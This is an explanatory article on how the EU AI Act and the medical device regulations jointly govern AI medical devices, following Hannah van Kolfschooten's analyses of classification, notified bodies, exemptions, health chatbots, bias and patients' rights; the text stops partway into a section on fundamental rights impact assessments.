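# Hannah van Kolfschooten on how the EU AI Act fits with medical device rules

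## How do the AI Act and the medical device rules apply to the same product?

Software that helps diagnose or treat patients in the European Union can fall under both the EU's medical device rules and its AI Act. The device rules are two 2017 regulations, the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR). The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and covers AI in every sector, including recruitment and credit scoring. A medical device that is or contains an AI system (an AI medical device) may have to comply with both sets of rules.

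Hannah van Kolfschooten, a health lawyer at the University of Basel and formerly at the University of Amsterdam, studies how this combination affects patients. She also belongs to an advisory group of the World Health Organization's regional office for Europe. Her main papers on the subject are *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* (2023), which examines the proposed AI Act, and *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act (2024)*, which examines the final text and was co-written with Janneke van Oirschot of Health Action International.

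### Devices, classes and notified bodies

Van Kolfschooten says the MDR covers more than 500,000 types of product, from plasters and pacemakers to software. The IVDR covers tests on samples from the body, such as blood tests, and software that interprets them.

Whether software is a medical device depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer states for it. If the manufacturer offers a program for diagnosing, preventing or treating disease, the program is a medical device, whatever technique it uses.

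The MDR sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and the IVDR sorts tests into classes A to D. Before sale, every device must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements. Manufacturers assess most class I devices themselves, but a notified body must take part from class IIa upwards. Notified bodies are independent organisations, mostly private, that national authorities designate to carry out these assessments.

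The MDR has a separate classification rule for software, Rule 11. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if a decision could lead to serious deterioration or a surgical intervention, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I. Van Kolfschooten concluded that most AI medical devices would be in at least class IIa or IIb, and would therefore need assessment by a notified body.

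### When a device is also high-risk AI

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk AI systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment under that law. Both device regulations are in Section A of Annex I, which lists the laws whose products must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. An attempt to move both regulations to the lighter Section B failed in 2026.

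Software that is itself a device automatically meets the first condition. The concept of a safety component matters for AI inside a larger machine. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of robot-assisted surgery. In July 2026 the legislators narrowed this concept through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. An AI function that serves only convenience, automation or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

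Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot took the second condition to mean that, generally, only devices of class IIa or higher are high-risk AI. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) similarly write "usually Class IIa or higher" in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. A lawyer quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* puts the threshold at roughly class IIa and above, and adds "most IVDs".

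In June 2025 two groups of member-state representatives, the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) and the Artificial Intelligence Board, issued joint guidance (MDCG 2025-6, AIB 2025-1). The guidance goes through the device classes one by one (MDCG, 2025). The threshold is low under the IVDR, where products in classes B, C and D and sterile class A products all need a notified body. Under the MDR, class I devices also need one if they are sterile, have a measuring function or are reusable surgical instruments. So do most of the products without a medical purpose that the MDR covers through its Annex XVI.

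The 2024 shorthand therefore works for most software under the MDR but understates the reach of Article 6(1). The class I exceptions matter little for stand-alone software, which is not sterilised, and more for AI built into hardware. The Digital Omnibus probably leaves these exceptions in place. It disregards third-party assessments that a product needs solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, but contaminated instruments and wrong measurements are health risks.

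The MDCG explained that a device's class under the MDR determines its status under the AI Act, and that high-risk status under the Act does not move a device into a higher MDR class. The EU can therefore widen or narrow the AI Act's strict regime for medicine by changing a classification rule in the MDR, without amending the Act. In December 2025, the Commission proposed such a change to Rule 11, with class I as the starting point for software. Freyer and colleagues expect little to change, because the proposed wording would still put even software that informs care in non-serious situations in class IIa.

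### What the AI Act adds for providers

The duties fall mainly on the provider, who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. For a medical device, this is normally the manufacturer. Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself, and Article 17 sets those for the provider's organisation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) explains what each article means for medical AI, and the MDCG compared the Act's requirements on most of the same topics with the device rules.

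| AI Act article | What the provider must do | What the device rules already require |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Continuous risk management, centred on safety and performance |
| 10, data governance | Use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible; examine them for bias | Sound clinical data that represent the intended use |
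| 11, technical documentation | Document design choices, data, computing resources and test results | A technical file on the software, its architecture and its risks |
| 12, logging | Build in automatic recording of events | Traceability of the device through the supply chain |
| 13, transparency | Enable the deployer, such as a hospital, to interpret the output and use it properly | Instructions on purpose, operation and limitations |
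| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can supervise it and intervene | Safe design that takes account of user error |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Test performance and guard against AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning | Proof of clinical performance; general IT security |
| 17, quality management | Run a written system that covers at least thirteen aspects, including data management | A quality management system for the device |

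The requirements for risk management, documentation and quality management overlap a good deal. The data row shows a difference, since the device rules mainly require evidence that the finished product works in patients, while Article 10 covers the data used to train the model. The logging requirement is also new. Under the MDR, a hospital can trace a scanner to its factory without having any record of what the scanner's algorithm did on a given day.

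### An example: software that reads mammograms

Van Kolfschooten names detecting early signs of breast cancer in mammograms as one use of medical AI. Suppose a company sells software that flags suspected tumours. The company first states the software's intended purpose, which is to analyse breast X-rays and direct radiologists to areas that may be cancerous. That is diagnosis, so the software is a medical device. It is also an AI system because it uses a trained model to infer its output from the images.

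The manufacturer then has to classify the program, which belongs in at least class IIa because it supplies information for a diagnostic decision. A false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy and a missed tumour can be fatal, so the manufacturer would have to consider class IIb or even III. The choice makes no difference under the AI Act. All three classes require a notified body and the software is itself the device, so it meets both conditions of Article 6(1) in any of them.

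The manufacturer now assembles the technical file. For the MDR, it describes the software and its risks and presents a clinical evaluation showing that the program performs safely in its intended patients. For the AI Act, it adds where the training images came from, how well they represent those patients, how the model performed against metrics the company set beforehand, what the logs record and how a radiologist can overrule a flag. Article 11(2) of the AI Act provides for a single file for all of this. The details about data matter because radiology algorithms, Khan and Saeed note, typically lose accuracy when hospitals use them with scanners, imaging procedures or populations that differ from those in the training data.

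A notified body audits the company's quality management system, reviews the documentation and, in the same procedure, checks compliance with the AI Act's requirements. Annex VII of the Act gives it the right to see the training, validation and test data and, as a last resort, the trained model. Van Kolfschooten warned in 2023 that manufacturers might withhold details of algorithms and datasets from notified bodies, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of data protection law. The right of access addresses the competitive concern better than the data protection one.

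Notified bodies do not review every file before issuing a certificate, however. For class IIa, they examine at least one representative device in each category, and for class IIb at least one in each narrower "generic device group". The MDCG confirmed that the same sampling applies to the documentation the AI Act requires. A company with several class IIa imaging programs could therefore get its certificate before anyone outside the company has read the file on the mammogram software.

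Once it has the certificate, the manufacturer declares conformity and affixes the CE mark, which allows it to sell the device throughout the EU. If it later retrains the model, the change may count as a "substantial modification" and require a new assessment. It can avoid this by describing the change in advance, so that the notified body covers it in the first assessment. For now, only the MDR steps are compulsory, because the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to devices from 2 August 2028.

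### One procedure, two sets of requirements

Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot described the AI Act as "an extra level of regulation" that becomes part of the regular conformity assessment for devices. Article 43(3) of the amended Act confirms this. The provider follows the device procedure, and the AI requirements "shall be part of that assessment". This applies even if the product also appears in Annex III, the Act's separate list of high-risk uses. The MDCG gives the example of emergency triage software that qualifies as a device.

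In her 2023 paper, she was less definite on this point, writing of both "a parallel pre-market authorization regime" and AI requirements that would "melt" into the device framework. The legislators chose the second arrangement for procedure but kept the AI requirements distinct. A mammogram program with flawless clinical evidence under the MDR still fails if its training data fall short of Article 10 of the AI Act.

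In the same paper she argued that the two laws are closely related. Both follow the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common model for product law, under which the manufacturer is responsible for the product and must show that it conforms before selling it. But the AI Act also aims to protect fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, and van Kolfschooten suggested that it could add a "fundamental rights" layer to the MDR. She doubted how much this layer would achieve, since both laws regulate the product and contain little about how doctors and patients use it.

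According to the MDCG, risk management for high-risk devices must include risks to fundamental rights, and validation must include checks that the system does not infringe those rights. Notified bodies, which usually assess safety and clinical performance, therefore also have to consider fundamental rights. Their association, Team-NB, listed this among the conditions for workable assessments in *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), along with timely national laws and harmonised standards.

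Manufacturers object to having two sets of rules at all. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the European and German trade associations, MedTech Europe and BVMed, campaigned for products to be regulated only through the device rules. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, link the overlap to higher development and approval costs and to longer reviews by notified bodies. They do not estimate how much of this is due to the AI Act. Its high-risk duties did not yet apply when they wrote, so any effect so far can come only from preparing for those duties or expecting them.

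The joint guidance removes much of the paperwork that companies feared. They can keep one technical file, extend their existing quality management system and go through one assessment. Article 8(2) of the Act makes this integration optional for manufacturers, and the MDCG "strongly encouraged" them to choose it. But the guidance is not binding, and no guidance can cancel a statutory requirement. Its answers on data governance and substantial modifications are also incomplete, because the MDCG and the Board referred readers to Commission guidelines that did not yet exist.

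The legislators rejected the charge of duplication in the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, writing that the AI Act deals with risks specific to AI and complements product laws "without duplicating them". That claim is fair for training data and logs but overstated for risk management and quality management, where a company faces two overlapping texts. The legislators also made a concession to industry by requiring the Commission to adopt delegated acts, which are binding rules under a power in the Act, by 2 August 2027. These must limit particular AI requirements where product law protects people at least as well. Guidelines on reducing the burden are due a day earlier, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) already include a section on the subject.

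### Whether there will be enough notified bodies

All of this depends on a small number of notified bodies. All 53 bodies designated under the MDR, the IVDR or both took part in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *20th NB survey* (2026), part of a study for the Commission. The institute also counted 53 in its *19th NB survey* (2026). Three years earlier, Van Kolfschooten had questioned whether notified bodies could review large datasets and opaque algorithms. She recalled that EU health ministers had voiced concern about the bodies' capacity in 2022, and objected that the AI Act "only adds more tasks".

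The notified bodies agree with her. Taylor (2025), in *Notified bodies highlight issue that could ‘massively hinder’ AI regulation*, reported that Team-NB, their association, warned the Commission in October 2025 that a shortage of organisations to review AI devices could "massively hinder" the Act. In May 2026 Team-NB added that its members might need a fresh designation under the AI Act, and that the procedures might start only in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices. Team-NB has an interest in lighter designation rules for its members, but its estimate is correct, since early 2027 to August 2028 is about a year and a half.

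The final text of the Digital Omnibus eases the pressure by letting notified bodies under the device rules assess high-risk AI under their existing designation, provided the authorities have checked certain requirements on independence and competence. The notified bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A single application can cover both designations, but only if the device rules provide for such a procedure.

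The wording leaves it unclear when the interim power ends. According to a recital, it lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the high-risk duties begin to apply to devices. The article sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power. Because the article takes precedence over the recital, a body that applies in time could keep assessing devices while it waits for a decision. If the recital's limit applied, the body would have to stop after the 18 months until it received the new designation.

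## Which health AI falls outside the strict rules?

Many health products that use AI never go to a notified body. Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot sorted health AI by the duties the AI Act attaches to it, and much of what they listed carries few or none.

| Group | Their examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring that decides who gets health benefits | Nobody may sell or use it |
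| High-risk | AI medical devices; certain uses in insurance, emergency care and public benefits | All the high-risk requirements, plus duties for deployers |
| Low-risk | Chatbots that advise on wellbeing; sensors that detect wandering in care homes or track food intake at home; medical images with tumours added or removed by AI | Transparency; AI literacy of staff |
| Minimal-risk | Hospital administration; pharmaceutical research | None |
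| General-purpose models | Language models that take clinical notes, discover drugs or generate synthetic patient data | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; more for models with systemic risk |

They also counted apps that monitor mood or recommend diets as low-risk. A product is called "low-risk" or "minimal-risk" if it fits none of the stricter categories, so neither label means that anyone has found it safe. General-purpose models have their own row because the duties for them fall on the model's developer. A product built on such a model can still be high-risk or low-risk, depending on its use.

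Two of these entries need correcting. The AI literacy duty in Article 4 applies to every AI system, including hospital administration software, although the Digital Omnibus weakened it in July 2026. Companies and hospitals must now "support the development" of their staff's AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee any particular level. Some mood apps can be high-risk, because Annex III includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data. This can cover apps that infer mood from a user's voice or face, but not apps that ask users to type in how they feel.

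### Three ways out

A product with no medical purpose is not a medical device, so the MDR excludes lifestyle and wellbeing software. Ebers (2024), in *AI Robotics in Healthcare*, gives the examples of apps that suggest exercises, offer nutrition tips or store a user's weight. Software that only stores or displays patient data is also outside the MDR. The manufacturer's labels, instructions and advertising determine the intended purpose, so companies have a lot of control over which rules apply to them. Ebers writes that more and more companies label their products as non-medical to avoid the MDR, but he gives no figures.

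In its "Active Two" ruling, Germany's Federal Supreme Court held that manufacturers may not arbitrarily restrict a product's stated purpose. If they do, the objective purpose applies instead. The EU Court of Justice has regularly relied on the manufacturer's intention, but when Ebers wrote, it had not yet faced a case that looked like evasion. Ebers called the line between high-risk and low-risk health AI "arbitrary" and wanted basic rules and external audits for all of it. Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot asked only for guidelines and standards that ensure all health-related AI is monitored.

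A medical device can also fall outside the high-risk rules if its class doesn't require assessment by a notified body, which for software under the MDR means class I. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, however, Rule 11 leaves virtually no medical device software in that class. In Health Action International's April 2024 fact sheet *Unpacking the AI Act*, van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot stated that all AI-based medical devices would be high-risk. In their later journal article, they replaced this with the class IIa threshold, which is more accurate but makes little practical difference for software.

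Health AI can also fall outside the strict rules because the AI Act exempts it entirely. Systems for national security are exempt, and van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot give screening for biological threats as a health example. They also warn that the exemption for scientific research could leave patients in clinical trials without the Act's protection. That exemption covers systems developed and put into service solely for research, so a hospital cannot rely on it for a tool that it also uses in ordinary care. The exemption does not affect the MDR, whose rules on clinical investigations still apply if the algorithm in a trial is an experimental device.

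### Health uses that Annex III brings back

Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot identified four health uses in Annex III, which are high-risk even if the product is not a medical device:

- assessing risks and setting prices for health insurance
- classifying emergency calls and dispatching medical aid
- triaging emergency patients
- deciding, for a public authority, who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare

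An insurer's pricing model can make cover unaffordable, even though it isn't used to diagnose or treat anyone. All four uses affect whether people get care or how quickly they get it. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027, eight months before those for devices.

Providers can still avoid these duties if their system meets certain conditions and poses no significant risk of harm. They assess this themselves, but must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database. The EU's Digital Omnibus kept the registration duty but reduced the information providers must enter.

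A triage chatbot that ranks patients in an emergency department is high-risk under Annex III of the Act. One that tells people at home whether to see a doctor is not listed there, so its status depends on whether it is a medical device. The 2024 fact sheet was therefore too broad in naming triage chatbots among the products that the Act would not cover.

### One language model, two products

Suppose a company builds a chat app on a large language model and sells it in two versions. It advertises one as a wellbeing companion for talking about the day, and the other as a tool that helps doctors detect depression. Both versions could use the same model and even produce the same conversations.

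| | Wellbeing companion | Depression detector |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device? | No, as long as the company makes no medical claims | Yes, because its purpose is diagnosis |
| Class under Rule 11 | None | At least IIa, and higher if errors could cause serious harm |
| Outside check before sale | None | Notified body |
| Clinical evidence | None required | Clinical evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards |
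| AI Act duties | Tell users that they are talking to AI; support staff literacy; avoid prohibited manipulation | The same, plus the high-risk requirements from August 2028 |

The developer of the underlying model has the same general-purpose duties in both cases. For the depression detector, the company also needs enough information about the model to meet the high-risk requirements. Article 25 of the amended Act therefore requires the company and its supplier to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide. This applies even to general-purpose models with an open-source licence.

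Van Kolfschooten's June 2024 slides, *The EU regulatory framework on medical AI tools*, list "AI medical chatbots" as low-risk. This is wrong as a general rule, as the depression detector shows, because a chatbot with a stated medical purpose is a medical device, normally in class IIa or higher. She may have meant chatbots whose makers claim no such purpose, since she says on another slide that AI apps are often not medical devices. The journal article avoids the problem by listing "AI-chatbots providing advice on wellbeing" instead.

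Law for Health and Life's *Regulatory gaps in AI-powered medical chatbots* (2025) reports that by March 2025 van Kolfschooten was distinguishing certified medical chatbots, which face strict oversight, from general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. People were using these general-purpose tools to summarise medical records and draft messages to patients, although they were not designed or certified for healthcare.

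### Chatbots as "shadow health systems"

In *Emerging shadow health systems* (2026), van Kolfschooten and Tjaša Petročnik, a researcher at Tilburg University, extended this concern from individual tools to their combined effect. They use the term "shadow health systems" for privately run services that do some of the work of healthcare without its specific safeguards. Their main example is ChatGPT Health, which can draw on a user's medical records and health apps. OpenAI launched it in the United States in January 2026, and it was not available in the EU, the United Kingdom or Switzerland when they wrote.

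They argue that such chatbots could change how whole populations use healthcare. A chatbot that makes mild symptoms sound serious sends more people to doctors who are already busy, and one that makes serious symptoms sound mild leads people to wait too long. Errors could also widen existing health inequalities, because patients without good access to care may be unable to check the chatbot's advice with a doctor.

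As evidence of use, Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik cite OpenAI's report that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. This is the company's own figure and isn't specific to Europe. It shows huge demand, but not how many of those people then skip or delay a visit to a doctor. The claim that chatbots sometimes replace regulated care is plausible, but Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik collected no data themselves and have not measured how often it happens. They cite studies that found uneven accuracy when chatbots judge how urgent symptoms are, and they call for research on real-world effects.

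The AI Act's general duties still apply to these chatbots, as do product safety, consumer and data protection law. But there are no product safety standards for health chatbots yet, consumer law mainly protects people's economic interests, and data protection law leaves much to individual users' consent. None of these laws requires a company to show before launch that its health advice is clinically sound.

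Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik propose three ways to close the gap, each with a difficulty:

- **A presumption of medical purpose.** The Commission could clarify that software which processes clinical-grade health data and gives personalised guidance counts as medical unless shown otherwise. This goes directly to the problem, but the MDR's definition depends on the manufacturer's intention, so the change would probably need legislation rather than guidance.
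- **Annex XVI of the MDR.** This annex covers products without a medical purpose, such as cosmetic contact lenses. Adding health chatbots would bring them under the MDR. The AI Act's high-risk duties would follow only if their class also required a notified body, and Rule 11 reserves its higher classes mainly for software with a medical role.
- **Annex III of the AI Act.** The Commission can add uses by delegated act, but Article 7 confines it to areas that the annex already covers. Health advice for consumers does not clearly belong to any of them.

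In ICT&Health's *US medical AI tools can't simply be transplanted to Europe* (2026), van Kolfschooten said that chatbots differ from books and websites, which provide static information, because chatbots hold personalised conversations, interpret symptoms and may replace contact with a professional. She was responding to an interviewer's objection that people have long looked up their symptoms in books and on Google, and nobody regulated those sources as healthcare.

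Her answer works well for books but less well for search engines, since Google now shows AI-written summaries above its results for health questions. If a tool's function determines whether it needs safeguards, some search services may need them too. Her answer also leaves open how strict the rules should be. Someone who cannot get an appointment may have no source of advice other than a chatbot, and van Kolfschooten and Petročnik accept that these tools can make health information easier to obtain. They want proportionate duties rather than a ban.

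### AI that hospitals make themselves

Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot pointed out that hospitals become providers under the AI Act when they develop AI for their own use. Their example is triage software that several hospitals trained on their own patient data during the COVID-19 pandemic. The scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026) confirms that the Act covers those who put a system into service as well as those who sell it.

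A provider has the strict duties only if its system is high-risk, and they did not discuss how Article 5(5) of the MDR affects this. That article exempts in-house devices, which a health institution makes and uses itself, from the conformity assessment procedure. The institution must still meet the MDR's general safety and performance requirements. It may not produce the device on an industrial scale or transfer it to another legal entity, and no equivalent device may be available on the market. According to an MDCG table that the law firm Hogan Lovells reproduces, in-house devices are not high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act because no notified body takes part.

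Annex III applies whether or not a notified body must assess the software, so the pandemic example still holds where the software triages emergency patients. A hospital that builds such a tool must meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The same hospital would not have to meet them for a tumour detector it builds for its own radiologists, but a company selling a similar detector would.

The European Commission's proposed device reform would widen the in-house exemption. Hospitals could transfer in-house devices to other health institutions where public health, patient health or patient safety justifies it. If an equivalent product came onto the market, a hospital could keep making and using its own version for up to ten years.

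Freyer and colleagues see benefits for hospitals that develop their own tools, but doubt that the conditions would restrict software much. Patient health is a ground for transferring a device, but every medical device serves patient health, so this condition excludes little. A developer can also add a feature and then argue that no equivalent device exists. They also warn that a commercial developer could supply software to patients under a hospital's responsibility, without its own conformity assessment. A draft report in the European Parliament would also reduce transparency by removing the requirement that hospitals make a public declaration about their in-house devices.

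### How the boundary is moving

The Digital Omnibus has already moved the boundary for AI built into a larger device by narrowing the definition of "safety component". The new definition depends partly on whether the provider intends the AI to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, so the company's own description matters, as it does for medical purpose. AI that only schedules appointments on an MRI scanner would normally fall outside the definition. AI that sharpens the scanner's images would probably fall within it if a fault could hide a tumour, whatever the company intended, even though it might look like mere "performance optimisation".

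Lawyers disagree about what the proposed revision of Rule 11 would do. Software would be in class I by default and move to a higher class depending on how strongly its output influences care and how serious the patient's situation is. In *The EU's 2025 proposal* (2025), Baker McKenzie expects software to be among the products that move into lower classes, and identifies the end of notified body assessment as the main benefit. Bristows argues in *European Commission proposes dramatic simplification overhaul* that the new wording would only confirm how little class I software exists.

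Freyer and colleagues also think that class I would probably remain exceptional. They cite the proposed wording for non-serious situations and a separate rule, which the Commission would leave unchanged, that gives a device the highest class any applicable provision assigns. This reading is the more convincing one because it follows from the text of the rules. The Commission's explanation also supports it, since its examples of devices moving to a lower class are surgical instruments and accessories for implants, not software.

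The revision could still make classification mistakes more serious. A product's class would depend largely on whether the software "informs" clinical decisions or "drives" them, and Freyer and colleagues object that the proposal moves this vague distinction to the boundary of class I. A manufacturer that wrongly chose class I would sell its product without review by a notified body and would also treat it as exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties.

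The Commission has proposed a new Article 4a of the MDR to settle some of these disputes. It would let authorities, notified bodies, manufacturers and developers ask an expert panel whether a product is a medical device and, if so, which class it belongs in. Patients and their organisations could not ask the panel.

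## What protection do patients still lack when both laws apply?

The mammogram software example can also be told from the patient's side. In 2029 a woman of 72 has a screening mammogram at a public hospital. The software flags nothing, the radiologist agrees, and a year later another doctor finds a tumour that was already visible on the old image. The patient may want to know whether the hospital used AI, whether the software works as well for women her age as for younger women, and why it didn't flag her image. She may also want someone to be held responsible for the mistake.

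Van Kolfschooten has long doubted that EU law protects patients enough. In her 2022 Common Market Law Review article, *EU Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, she argued that discrimination, loss of privacy and opaque decisions are worse problems in healthcare than elsewhere. She wrote that the EU was promoting medical AI while it remained unclear whether it could protect patients' rights to the same extent.

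Patients' protection depends a good deal on when the product first came on the market. The European Union confirmed in the Digital Omnibus that the AI Act's high-risk rules, which start to apply to devices in August 2028, do not cover devices already on sale before then unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that sold one copy in 2027 can keep selling identical copies without meeting the high-risk requirements, and hospitals that use them are exempt from the deployer duties too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but the provision does not make clear whether a public hospital is a public authority. Van Kolfschooten told ICT&Health in August 2026 that long delays would postpone important safeguards. The exemption for unchanged products could last much longer than the delay.

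Suppose, then, that the company launched this version after August 2028, so that both laws apply in full.

### Bias, stage by stage

In her 2023 paper, van Kolfschooten described an "AI cycle of health inequity", in which existing discrimination in healthcare enters an AI system, which reproduces it and causes avoidable differences in health between groups. She used age as her test case and found sources of bias at three stages.

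| Stage | Source of bias | Her example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Historical: the data describe a world that has changed | 2015 figures on how many people aged 65–74 look up health information online (24.5%, against 36.16% in 2022) |
| Data | Representation: a group is missing | Clinical trials that leave out older adults |
| Data | Measurement: records or labels are wrong | The same variables for heart disease in women and men |
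| Modelling | Algorithmic: a variable is a poor stand-in | Age as a proxy for willingness to have breast cancer surgery |
| Modelling | Aggregation: one model for groups that differ | Ignoring unusual symptoms of disease in older adults |
| Modelling | Evaluation: test patients differ from real ones | Testing a tool for late-stage Alzheimer's on people with preclinical disease |
| Application | Systemic: an institution's routines favour some people | Requiring patients to enter health data online |
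| Application | Human: clinicians act on stereotypes | Not offering technology to an older patient who supposedly won't understand it |

Van Kolfschooten calls the biases of the first two stages technical and those of the third contextual. Bias at one stage adds to bias at the others. If trials leave out older women, the software learns less about them and performs worse for them, and the poor results then seem to confirm the stereotype.

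The MDR requires manufacturers to evaluate a device clinically for its target population, state in their clinical investigation plans how they will minimise bias, and monitor performance after sale. Van Kolfschooten thinks these duties could reveal technical biases that would otherwise go unnoticed, but she lists eight shortcomings. The most serious for the 72-year-old patient is that the MDR broadly distinguishes only adults, children and infants. A manufacturer can therefore evaluate its software on "adults" without showing separate results for women over 70.

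The MDR also does not require manufacturers to disclose the "ground truth", the reference answers they used to train and test a model. For mammograms, these answers often come from radiologists. If the radiologists tended to miss tumours in older women, software that copied them would miss the same tumours and still score well. Patients and doctors cannot look up the test results for software in class IIa or IIb either, because only implants and class III devices need a public summary of safety and clinical performance.

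Van Kolfschooten also objected that notified bodies had no guidance on assessing bias, so each could choose its own method and manufacturers could look for the most lenient body. The problem remained in 2026. Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, reviewed 70 academic studies from 2018 to 2025. They reported that there were no harmonised standards for AI medical devices, that the lack of accepted standards was particularly noticeable for bias and data quality, and that most MDCG guidelines did not mention AI. Because their review covers the problems that academics write about, it does not show how many biased devices reach patients.

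### What Article 10 adds

Under Article 10 of the AI Act, the provider must examine its data for bias and take steps to prevent and correct any that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination. It must also consider the setting in which people will use the system. These duties address most of the technical biases in the table, including unrepresentative training images and test images from the wrong patients. Van Kolfschooten analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal, which called for data "free of errors, and complete". The final wording is less strict, so the safeguard is somewhat weaker than the one she assessed.

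Article 10 leaves two gaps. It does not tell the provider how finely to divide its patients, so a company might check for differences by ethnic origin and never look at age. The duty also depends on the product's intended purpose. Van Kolfschooten imagines a tool for predicting which COVID-19 patients need intubation, intended only for white men aged 45 to 65 in well-equipped hospitals. Everyone else either goes without it or relies on a doctor's judgement that it is safe for them. The mammogram company could similarly limit its product to women aged 50 to 69. That would be honest, and safer than a broad claim without evidence, but the hospital would bear the risk of using it on a woman of 72.

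Van Kolfschooten's concern about data protection law also applies to tests for bias, which may need sensitive data such as ethnic origin. The law has moved closer to her position on this point. A new Article 4a, which replaces part of Article 10, allows providers to use sensitive data when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must protect the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The European Union extended this permission to deployers, so the hospital may check whether the software performs worse for some of its own patients, but it is not required to.

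If van Kolfschooten is right about the MDR, the Commission's planned delegated acts should leave Article 10 of the AI Act largely intact, because the device rules offer no equivalent protection on training data.

Van Kolfschooten's main criticism still holds. Article 10 does little about the application stage, where a radiologist may trust the software too readily or a hospital may use it on the wrong patients. But her paper is a legal analysis of where the rules leave room for bias, and it doesn't measure how often bias harms anyone. In her ICT&Health interview, she said that some breast screening algorithms perform less well for women from minority backgrounds or with dense breast tissue, which leads to different rates of false positives. She cited no study or figures, so the remark only illustrates the risk. More varied training images might reduce the difference for women from minority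 backgrounds, but they might do less for women with dense breast tissue, whose mammograms are also harder for radiologists to read.

Van Kolfschooten points out that EU legislation prohibits discrimination in access to healthcare only on grounds of sex and of racial or ethnic origin, so it doesn't cover a patient who suspects age discrimination. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights does prohibit age discrimination, but the patient would still have to show that an opaque system caused it.

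### What the patient may know, demand and contest

Most of the AI Act's provisions for affected people apply only to the uses listed in Annex III. That list includes software that triages emergency patients but not software that reads mammograms.

| Protection | Emergency triage software | Mammogram software |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer must tell people that AI helps decide about them (Article 26(11)) | Yes | No |
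| Provider must enter the system in a public EU database | Yes | No |
| Some deployers must assess the impact on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Yes | No |
| Anyone may complain to an authority (Article 85) | Yes | Yes |
| Affected people may demand an explanation (Article 86) | Yes | No |

The AI Act does not require the hospital to tell the patient that software read her mammogram, because Article 26(11) covers only systems "referred to in Annex III". This is the amended wording in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the official consolidated text. Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot had pointed out this limit in their April 2024 fact sheet for Health Action International, and argued that people need this information most when a medical device is involved. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using any high-risk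 system at the workplace, so a hospital could have to tell its staff about the software but not its patients.

In her 2023 paper, van Kolfschooten expected manufacturers to register all high-risk AI medical devices in the public database, which would have made up for some of the MDR's secrecy. The final Act left medical devices out of the database, and the fact sheet called this a major shortcoming.

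Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot noted that the Act also gives patients no right to object when a health professional uses AI for a diagnosis, and the amended text still gives them none.

They also wrote that the right to an explanation does not apply to AI medical devices. That is correct for the mammogram software, because Article 86, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces as amended, covers decisions based on systems listed in Annex III. But the general claim is slightly too broad, because emergency triage software can be both a medical device and an Annex III system, and nothing in Article 86 excludes it. They also made the threshold sound slightly higher than it is. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, but the affected person judges whether those effects are adverse.

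Patients can complain under Article 85 of the AI Act, which is open to any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement of the Act and makes no exception for medical devices. In a footnote to her November 2024 preprint, *Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients' Rights*, van Kolfschooten mistakenly stated that Article 85 does not apply to AI medical devices. She and van Oirschot had described Article 85 correctly in an article published two months earlier.

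The patient's right to complain is weak. The authority must take her complaint into account in its market surveillance, but Article 85 does not entitle her to a decision on her case or to compensation. She also needs grounds to suspect a breach of the Act, which are hard to find if nobody told her that AI was involved. Patient organisations can complain too, and may be better able to notice a pattern across cases.

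### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Under Article 27, some deployers must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe how they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do, who will supervise it and what they will do if things go wrong. Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot made three criticisms of this duty, and the amended text supports some of them more than others.

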